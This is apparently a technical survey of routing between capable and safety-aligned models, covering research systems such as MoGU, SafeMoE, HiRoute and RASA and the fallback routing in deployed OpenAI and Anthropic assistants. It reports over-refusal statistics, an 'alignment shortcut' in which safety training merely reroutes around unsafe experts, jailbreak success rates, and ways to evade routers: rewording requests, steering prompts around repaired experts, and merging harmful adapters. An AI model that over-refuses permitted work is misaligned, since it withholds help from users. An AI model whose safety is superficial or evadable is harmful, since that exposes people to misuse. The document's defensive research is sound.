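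With a router that sends 3% of ordinary prompts and 10% of sensitive ones to the wrong policy, the system scores 79.8, which recovers 97% of the 8-point loss. But its unsafe rate is 7.8%, compared with 2% for the aligned policy alone.

Most routers output a probability that the prompt is sensitive, and the developer sets the threshold above which the aligned policy takes over. Lowering the threshold catches more sensitive prompts and misdirects more ordinary ones. The error rates in this table are invented, but they follow the usual pattern:

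| Ordinary prompts misdirected | Sensitive prompts misdirected | Score | Recovered share | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 79.9 | 0.99 | 16.5% |
| 3% | 10% | 79.8 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
| 10% | 4% | 79.2 | 0.90 | 4.3% |
| 25% | 1% | 78.0 | 0.75 | 2.6% |

Misdirecting one sensitive prompt adds 0.58 unsafe answers on average, while misdirecting one ordinary prompt loses 0.08 correct answers. Even if an unsafe answer is no worse than a wrong one, the error on the sensitive prompt costs about seven times as much. If an unsafe answer is as bad as *C* wrong ones, the best threshold is

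$$t = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.58\,C}$$

For *C* = 1, the router should send the aligned policy every prompt with at least a 12% chance of being sensitive. For *C* = 10, the threshold drops to 1.4%. The formula works only if the router's probabilities are calibrated.

Sensitive prompts are usually rare, so extra caution can lose more correct answers than it prevents unsafe ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are sensitive, moving from the second row of the table to the third prevents about 3.5 unsafe answers and loses 55 correct ones. A developer may well accept that trade-off.

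The arithmetic also holds only if misrouted prompts are typical of their kind. A harmful request disguised well enough to be misrouted is probably also more likely than average to get an unsafe answer, so the true unsafe rate could be higher.

### Mixing a willing and an unwilling responder

*MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early design, mixes two extreme policies, each a low-rank adapter trained on the same chat model. The "glad" responder learned to comply with 300 malicious instructions, and the "unwilling" responder learned to refuse 300 harmless ones. In every layer, a small router gives each responder a weight between 0 and 1, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the two responders' outputs.

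The router's training loss has two parts. The first rewards helpful answers to harmless instructions and refusals of malicious ones. The second directly pushes the weight on the right responder towards 1 and the weight on the wrong one towards 0. Without the second part, the average success rate of attacks on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 2.4% to 33.4%.

The mixture writes only the first five tokens of an answer, and the original chat model writes the rest, which preserves the original model's speed and quality. This is often enough to prevent a harmful answer, because an answer that opens with a refusal usually stays a refusal. It does not protect against an answer that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later.

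Du and colleagues compared the mixture with a system that refuses every prompt a separate classifier labels malicious. The table shows the average success rate across five kinds of jailbreak and the share of answers to 800 harmless prompts that contained a refusal phrase.

| Model | Jailbreaks, no defence (%) | Jailbreaks, classifier (%) | Jailbreaks, MoGU (%) | Refusals, no defence (%) | Refusals, classifier (%) | Refusals, MoGU (%) |
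|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| Vicuna | 46.6 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 2.05 |
| Falcon | 70.6 | 28.8 | 11.0 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 |

On Vicuna, the classifier cut the success rate of SAP30 attacks to zero but left that of AutoDAN attacks unchanged at 32%. The two systems learned to recognise malicious prompts in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a mix is always better than a hard choice.

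MoGU's refusal rate on Vicuna is probably a misprint. With 800 prompts, 16 refusals would be 2.00% and 17 would be 2.13%, so 2.05% is impossible. The intended figure may be 20.5%, because the follow-up, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *MoGU V2*, reports 22.9% for the same method on Vicuna. The original design evidently caused a good deal of over-refusal on some models:

| Model | Refusals, no defence (%) | Refusals, MoGU (%) | Refusals, MoGU V2 (%) |
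|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 22.9 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.1 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.9 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

The second version places routers only in the later half of the layers, where small classifiers trained on each layer's internal state had distinguished harmless from malicious instructions more reliably. It also trains adapters on part of each attention block together with the routers, so that the model's internal state and the routers can adapt to each other. Together, these changes cut the parameters added to Llama 2 from 273 million to 141 million. Over-refusal fell sharply on Vicuna and Qwen2, but on the two smaller models it remained at more than double the original rate.

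### Separate adapters for several aims

TrinityX has three adapters instead of two. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, trained one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, using a different dataset for each and leaving the base model frozen. At each feed-forward block, the router turns the model's internal state into a probability π for each adapter, multiplies it by a fixed importance weight γ, and adds up the outputs:

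$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \pi_i\, \gamma_i\, y_i$$

The paper calls this routing calibrated because two further terms in the training loss regulate it. One penalises sudden changes in the probabilities from one step to the next. The other is meant to keep several adapters in use, but as written it would do the opposite. It adds the entropy of the probabilities to the loss, so minimising the loss would favour relying on one adapter. An even three-way split has an entropy of 1.10, whereas a split of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11.

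On Llama 2 7B, TrinityX did better than H³Fusion, an earlier system that combines separately aligned models. In the helpfulness comparison, TrinityX had a win rate of 89.0% against 66.5% for H³Fusion, and 33.3% of its answers were unsafe against 46.0%. In the harmlessness comparison, the unsafe share was 23.1% against 33.0%. Some results are hard to interpret, since the harmlessness version scored 80.2% on the honesty test and the honesty version only 63.0%, even though the honesty data came from the same set of questions as the test. The three measures cover only alignment, so they can't show whether the design preserves skill in mathematics or programming.

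SafeMoE, from June 2026, has a more surprising set of specialists, because all of them are unsafe. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, argue that harmful answers contain detailed knowledge that a model needs if it is to say something useful instead of refusing. They trained one adapter on harmful answers in each of up to 18 categories, such as cybercrime, then froze the adapters and trained a router on only 800 safe, informative answers. For each token and layer, the router picks the two adapters with the highest scores and adds their weighted outputs to that of the base model:

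$$h = Wx + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 2}} w_i\, B_i A_i\, x$$

With 18 adapters, the share of safe answers from Mistral-7B rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, and the informativeness of the safe answers, which an AI judge scored out of 10, rose from 5.6 to 8.1. The controls are more revealing. These are averages over the four categories from which the router's training answers came:

| What the adapters learned from | Router data | Safe answers (%) | Informativeness |
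|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (SafeMoE with four adapters) | 800 safe answers | 83.5 | 7.5 |
| 8,000 safe answers | 800 safe answers | 88.2 | 8.2 |
| A fixed refusal | 800 safe answers | 99.5 | 5.2 |
| General knowledge of medicine, finance and similar fields | 800 safe answers | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| No adapters, SFT on 800 safe answers | – | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| No adapters, SFT on 8,000 safe answers | – | 74.0 | 6.5 |

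Adapters trained on safe answers alone beat the unsafe ones on both measures, so harmful data isn't necessary. However, they needed ten times as many safe answers. Safe adapters trained on only the 800 answers gave safe responses 73.1% of the time. The argument for unsafe specialists is therefore their lower cost, as Hashemzadeh and colleagues say themselves. A developer who can collect several thousand good safe answers has little reason to build harmful adapters.

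In a version that used one adapter at a time, choosing an adapter for each token gave 84% safe answers, but choosing once, based on the last token of the prompt, made the model's answers unsafe. That makes sense when every specialist is unsafe, because the router has no safe one to choose. Routing once per prompt can work only if at least one policy can handle the prompt well on its own.

SafeMoE refused only 1.9% of harmless prompts on a test of over-refusal, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge trade-offs on MMLU and GSM8K and leave them for future work. The evidence is therefore stronger that the design makes safe answers more useful than that it reduces an alignment tax.

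### A gate that ordinary prompts can bypass

*HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the arithmetic above, because it first classifies each prompt as safe or risky and mixes specialists only for the risky ones. It leaves the chat model's weights unchanged and trains soft prompts, which are short sequences of numerical vectors that the model processes along with the user's text. A router estimates the probability that the user's prompt is safe. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the original model answers alone. Otherwise, the system adds a shared safety soft prompt and a mixture of four specialised ones, for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence.

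The router scores each of the four risks separately, so one request can involve several. Scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 total 2.0, and dividing each score by 2.0 gives the four prompts weights of 45%, 15%, 30% and 10%.

Raising the threshold sends more prompts through the safety branch. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, this had the following effect on validation data:

| Probability of being safe needed to bypass the safety branch | Unsafe answers on JailbreakBench (%) | GSM8K (%) |
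|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18.0 | 50.5 |
| 0.70 | 11.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.80 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 48.0 |

The first 8-point fall in unsafe answers cost half a point of arithmetic, and the next 5-point fall cost 2 points. The scores are consistent with 200 questions in each test, in which case the whole fall on GSM8K is five problems. Chen and colleagues chose 0.95 for their main tests, which compare HiRoute with methods that apply one safety prompt to every input:

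| Method | Safe answers, average of three tests (%) | GSM8K (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.2 | 51.0 | 1.2 |
| RPO | 91.5 | 46.5 | 40.5 |
| DRO | 90.7 | 42.5 | 18.0 |
| HiRoute | 93.2 | 48.0 | 2.5 |

HiRoute was the safest of the four and kept more arithmetic ability than the other two defences. The largest difference was in over-refusal, which makes sense if most harmless prompts bypassed the safety branch. The results on Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, were less favourable. HiRoute raised the model's safety from 40.2% to 94.8%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.04 to 5.41 and over-refusal rose from 3% to 7%.

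On Mistral, the shared prompt alone produced safer but less helpful answers than the specialised prompts alone. It made 91.5% of answers safe, against 71.0%, but scored 5.3 out of 10 for helpfulness, against 7.4. In a separate comparison, using the router's weights for the four specialised prompts instead of equal weights raised the share of safe answers only from 65.2% to 69.8%.

The router's accuracy is modest. On test data, it recognised between 80% and 89% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, and 85.5% on Mistral. The threshold results suggest that the prompts it misses are more likely than average to get unsafe answers. At a threshold of 0.50, the system answered 18% of JailbreakBench prompts unsafely, compared with 5% at a threshold of 0.95 and about 35% for the original Mistral model. If the router missed 14.5% of the benchmark, as it did on the test data, the original model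 must have answered nearly all of the missed prompts unsafely. Otherwise, the router missed far more than 14.5%. A developer should therefore measure the unsafe rate of the whole system directly, instead of calculating it from the router's accuracy.

### Safety training that changes only the routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, safety training can have a similar effect to adding a router, without the developer intending it. The training loss falls when the model refuses harmful requests. Training can achieve this by changing the experts that write harmful answers, or by changing the built-in router so that harmful requests no longer reach those experts, which stay unchanged.

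In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the second outcome an alignment shortcut. To test for it in OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, they recorded which experts the original model used when reading jailbreak prompts. They then forced the safety-trained model to use the same experts on those prompts. If training had repaired the experts, the model should have stayed safe. The table gives the share of harmless answers for three kinds of jailbreak. RASA is the team's alternative to ordinary safety training.

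| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Ordinary, old routing restored | RASA | RASA, old routing restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the old routing removed between half and three quarters of the safety gain from ordinary training. Some of the experts had therefore improved, but much of the gain depended on not routing to the others.

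The test somewhat favours RASA. In ordinary training, the experts and the router change together, so forcing the old routing choices on the trained model may disrupt it for reasons unrelated to safety. RASA trains its experts under fixed routing, so the old choices disturb it less. But an attack designed to steer prompts around the repaired experts gives further evidence. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA.

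RASA starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert, it compares how often the two versions activate it:

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused version})$$

An expert that is active for 40% of the jailbreaks and 15% of the refused versions has a Δ of 0.25. The method selects the experts with the largest Δ and trains only those to refuse, with the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route jailbreaks more like the refused versions. It alternates between these two steps.

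The selected experts seem to be the important ones for harmlessness. Restoring their original weights reduced the share of harmless answers from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 0.92.

After RASA training against all three kinds of jailbreak, GSM8K accuracy rose from 62% to 71% for OLMoE and fell from 94% to 92% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17% to 24% for OLMoE and from 5% to 24% for Qwen. Liang and colleagues report that ordinary safety training raised over-refusal to between 50% and 97%. RASA therefore causes much less over-refusal, but the nearly fivefold increase on Qwen is still a substantial alignment tax.

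The same shortcut can arise in any system whose developer trains the router and the policies together. A better safety score for the whole system doesn't show which part improved, so the developer should also switch off the router and test each policy on the sensitive prompts that the router is supposed to send elsewhere.

### Prompts that need both policies

Some prompts need both the capability policy's skill and the aligned policy's caution. A nurse might ask for the largest safe dose of a painkiller for a child who weighs 14 kilograms. The aligned policy may refuse or get the arithmetic wrong. The capability policy will probably calculate correctly, but it would do the same for someone who intended an overdose. Even a perfect router has to choose one of the two, so routing doesn't remove the alignment tax on these prompts.

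A weighted mix could combine the two, and HiRoute's mixture gives some support for this on requests that involve several risks. But mixing a policy that would answer with one that would refuse may produce a hesitant answer or a hesitant refusal, and none of these experiments tests difficult calculations on sensitive subjects. A developer who expects many such prompts should build a test set of them and score each answer for both correctness and safety, because separate averages would not show whether the same answers were both correct and safe.

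If the results are poor, the developer can train a third policy on these prompts with rewards for both aims. It would take less compute to have the capability policy write a draft and the aligned policy write the final answer with the draft in its context. If 5% of prompts need a draft, this adds roughly 5% to the compute used to generate answers. None of the routers above works this way, so the developer would need to check that the aligned policy neither copies harmful details from the draft nor discards correct ones.

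### Conversations that change topic

The router needs the whole conversation, or at least a good part of it. If it reads only the first message, it will send the rest of the conversation to the wrong policy when the topic changes. Reading only the latest message is no better, because "How much would it take?" is harmless after a question about paint but may not be after a question about sleeping pills.

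One precaution is to keep a conversation with the aligned policy once any message has looked sensitive, but this makes the router's small errors accumulate. If the router wrongly flags 3% of ordinary messages, independently, 46% of ordinary conversations will have moved to the aligned policy by the twentieth message. Over those 20 messages, the aligned policy writes 26% of the answers, and the recovered share falls from 0.97 to 0.74. Letting a conversation return to the capability policy after several clearly ordinary messages would limit the loss, but an attacker could also use this rule to return to that policy.

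There is little evidence on conversations with multiple exchanges, and HiRoute's tests consist mainly of single exchanges. Liang and colleagues tested models against an attacker that adapts its approach from one message to the next. The original model gave harmless answers to only 20% of these attacks. A version of RASA trained for conversations raised this to 45–55%, still far below the near-perfect results on single prompts.

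### The unaligned policy still exists

Routing doesn't make the capability policy safer, and users can reword a request until it gets through. In the example with a 7.8% unsafe rate, someone who tries ten independent rewordings has a 56% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. With the aligned policy alone, the chance would be 18%. Real rewordings aren't independent, but a persistent user can learn from each refusal, which raises the risk.

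In SafeMoE, an automated attacker that kept rewording its prompts succeeded on 1% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but on 25% of those from the dataset that supplied the harmful adapters' training data. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also warn that anyone with the model's weights can bypass the router or merge the harmful adapters into the base model. A developer who plans to publish the weights should therefore not rely on a router for safety.

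Making the capability policy somewhat safer can help more than improving the router. In the example, halving the share of misdirected sensitive prompts from 10% to 5% lowers the overall unsafe rate from 7.8% to 4.9%. Keeping the original router but reducing the capability policy's unsafe rate from 60% to 20% lowers the overall rate to 3.8%. That may require some safety training, but Latif and colleagues' results with VibeThinker-3B suggest that light training can work without reducing ability much.

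The system should also default to the aligned policy if the router crashes, times out or receives a prompt too long for it to process. A failure then lowers ability on ordinary prompts by 8 points, whereas defaulting to the capability policy would raise the unsafe rate on sensitive prompts to 60% until someone noticed the failure.

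## Routing between models in deployed assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used routing in public assistants, and their documents show some of its drawbacks. OpenAI's router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Anthropic's safeguards pass risky requests from a very capable model to a weaker one. Neither company routes between an aligned policy and an unaligned one, so their experience is only indirect evidence about the alignment tax.

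### OpenAI's router between speed and reasoning

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system of several models. The GPT-5 system card describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over. OpenAI continued to train the router on three signals: when users switched models themselves, how often they preferred the responses, and measured correctness. It planned to combine the models' abilities in a single model "in the near future".

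All the GPT-5 models had the same new form of safety training, so the router couldn't recover ability lost to that training by sending prompts to a model without it. The router's own training signals are more relevant to the alignment tax, because two of the three reflect what users like. A router trained on them could learn to favour the model with the more appealing answers even where the other is more often right. The third signal, measured correctness, discourages this, but only on prompts with answers that OpenAI can check.

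Some users disliked the router from the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that some found it opaque and unreliable because it didn't always pick the most capable version for the task. Others suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic model switching for users on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. A news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), gives the likely reason. In four months the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but it had also hurt daily user numbers because users preferred speed to better answers.

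Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching until 14 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. On 7 October, OpenAI began moving paying users to GPT-6 Sol, which covers every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, and a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, handles the Pro level. Users set the level with a slider, though the Business plan still has a setting that lets ChatGPT think for longer when the user has chosen Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

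OpenAI has partly carried out its 2025 plan. One named model now gives both quick answers and long reasoning, but most users have to choose between them manually. In Latif and colleagues' experiments, small Qwen3 models were less safe with thinking turned on, so both modes still need safety tests.

### Sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model

From September 2025, OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. The argument is that such a model can work through its safety guidance before it answers. OpenAI kept this routing when it retired general automatic switching for Plus and Pro, saying that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The complaint about opacity applies even more strongly here, because a safety switch can override the user's choice of model.

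The effect of this routing is hard to judge, because OpenAI's two safety reports from that autumn don't measure it separately. The large improvement that OpenAI announced in October 2025 came from a different change, an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares that model's August and October versions on deliberately difficult conversations:

| Test | August version | October version |
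|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, signs of psychosis or mania (%) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Acceptable answers, emotional reliance on ChatGPT (%) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers (%) | 46 | 44 |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers stated as fact (%) | 49 | 52 |

This is a rare public comparison of safety and ability before and after an alignment update, and the apparent alignment tax is small. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions. If the two scores were independent, the 2-point drop would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so it could be due to chance. The update may also have included changes unrelated to safety.

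OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives safety results for each model but none for the automatic mode that routed between them. It mentions "routing to specific safer models" as a further measure OpenAI might take if monitoring showed a need. The safer model can differ by topic and change with each release. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on mental health but slightly worse on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. A developer who sends every sensitive prompt to one of two models should repeat the tests for each topic whenever either model changes.

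### Anthropic's fallback to a less capable model

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests for potential misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, another model answers instead. At launch, this was Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. The classifiers also look for distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

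The model that takes over is weaker but has its own safety training, so this setup differs from the split between a capability policy and an aligned policy that researchers have tested. It is meant to keep dangerous skills from people who might misuse them without training those skills out of Fable 5. Ordinary prompts still get Fable 5's full capability, while prompts near the dangerous subjects get weaker answers. Anthropic's announcements don't compare Fable 5 with a version trained to refuse the same requests, so outsiders can't tell how large an alignment tax the arrangement avoids.

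Anthropic has since changed the rules and extended them to other models. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also cover the later versions 5.1 and 5.5.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Some work on building advanced language models | Distillation |
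|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers | An Opus model answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback | Request blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Request blocked |

The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifiers again. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

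At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of answers from the weaker model would be under 3% if every session had ten messages that were equally likely to trigger a switch.

The loss also varies widely around the average. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student lost most of the model's benefit, while a web developer may never have noticed the safeguards. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that harmless requests set off the classifiers and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

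Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The help page for Opus 5.5 says only that most requests won't trigger a fallback. None of these announcements and help pages gives the share of flagged requests that were harmless, which would matter most for judging the downside of this routing.

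Because Fable 5 keeps its dangerous skills, the classifiers have to withstand deliberate attacks. Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, and the testers found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

### What "with fallback" means in a test result

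Benchmark results for these models sometimes carry the words "with fallback". *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch, lists a score for Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In this mode, Opus answers any question that the classifiers flag, and its answer counts towards the score. The result belongs to the pair of models:

$$\text{score} = (1-f)\, S_{\text{main}} + f\, S_{\text{fallback}}$$

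Here *f* is the share of questions flagged, and each *S* is a model's accuracy on the questions it answered. The score is 88% if the classifiers flag 10% of a test, the main model gets 90% of the rest right, and the fallback model gets 70% of the flagged questions right. If the classifiers block the flagged questions instead, those questions count as failures and the score is 81%. If the main model would also have got 90% of the flagged questions right, the safeguards lower the score by 2 points with fallback and 9 points with blocking.

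The mode also affects how to interpret safety results. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. Anthropic ran those tests in blocking mode, and the testers did not try to evade the safeguards. In the actual product, Opus 4.8 would have received the same requests and might have helped with some of them, so the tests do not show how much help a user could get from the whole system.

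Developers who test through Anthropic's programming interface (API) must set up fallback themselves, because it is not automatic. A flagged request returns a normal status code with a note that the model stopped. A test program that doesn't check for this note will mark the question wrong, and its results could make the safeguard look like a lack of ability.

### Separating users instead of prompts

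Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable 5 as Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. At launch, only selected organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure could use it, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists the model without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

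The choice of safeguards now depends on who is asking. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send identical prompts about a virus, which no classifier can tell apart, but checking the researcher's employer can distinguish the two people. Mistakes also expose more information, because a router that misclassifies a prompt releases one answer, whereas a company that approves the wrong person or misses a stolen account gives access to a whole subject. Legitimate users who haven't been through the checks still face the full restrictions.

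Anthropic also requires all traffic on models at this level, including business customers' data, to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. This is a drawback for customers with confidential material.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a finer-grained version of the same idea in *PALETTE*. For each sensitive subject, they train a small adapter that makes the model stop refusing questions about it. The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers and loads only those that match a user's verified permissions, adding them together if the user has several permissions. Anthropic can lift a safeguard by switching off an external classifier, but refusals trained into the model itself require an adapter.

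Changing the model itself can also affect how it handles other subjects. When Tan and colleagues allowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer chemistry questions, its refusal rate fell from 96% to 7% on chemistry, but also from 93% to 75% on biology. Its general ability hardly changed. The experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and no company is known to have deployed the method.

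### The costs of running several models

Sending a request to the wrong model first makes the user wait longer. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system runs it again on an Opus model, sometimes after Fable 5 has already written part of an answer. The Opus model can't use the intermediate results that Fable 5 stored for the conversation, so it has to process the conversation from the beginning. Anthropic gives users a credit for this repeated work but charges separately for the new answer. For biology, distillation and language-model development, it also charges for requests blocked before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks. A user can therefore pay for a request that the classifier flagged by mistake. Anthropic doesn't state in its help pages how much delay a switch adds.

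The provider also has to keep more models running. GPT-5 in ChatGPT needed at least four, counting the smaller versions that took over when users reached their usage limits. Anthropic still needs Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity requests to newer models, so it can't simply retire it when a better model is released.

Switching models can change the tone of a conversation. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its earlier chat model, so a user who moved from it to a reasoning model might have noticed a colder reply. This would matter most in the sensitive conversations that OpenAI rerouted, where a user in distress might take the change as a rejection. Neither company's documents measure the effect.

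Users can't allow for any of this if they don't know which model answered. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic at first altered Fable 5's answers to suspected distillation requests without notice. Researchers objected that a hidden drop in quality could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. It now shows a notice and labels the answer. WinBuzzer also points out that attackers can probe a visible safeguard more easily. In ChatGPT, the small models that take over at usage limits don't appear in the menu of models, so anyone testing the product needs to watch for a change partway through.

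Testing also takes more work, because it has to cover each model and the whole system, including conversations that switch models partway through. The audit of the model's behaviour in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes a section on the impact of fallback. The card also states that its evaluations "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. It contrasts this with an internal version that has no safeguards at all, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether the classifiers were running or whether another model answered some of the questions. A developer who publishes results for a routed system should report the scores of each model alone and of the whole system, along with the share of test prompts that each model answered.
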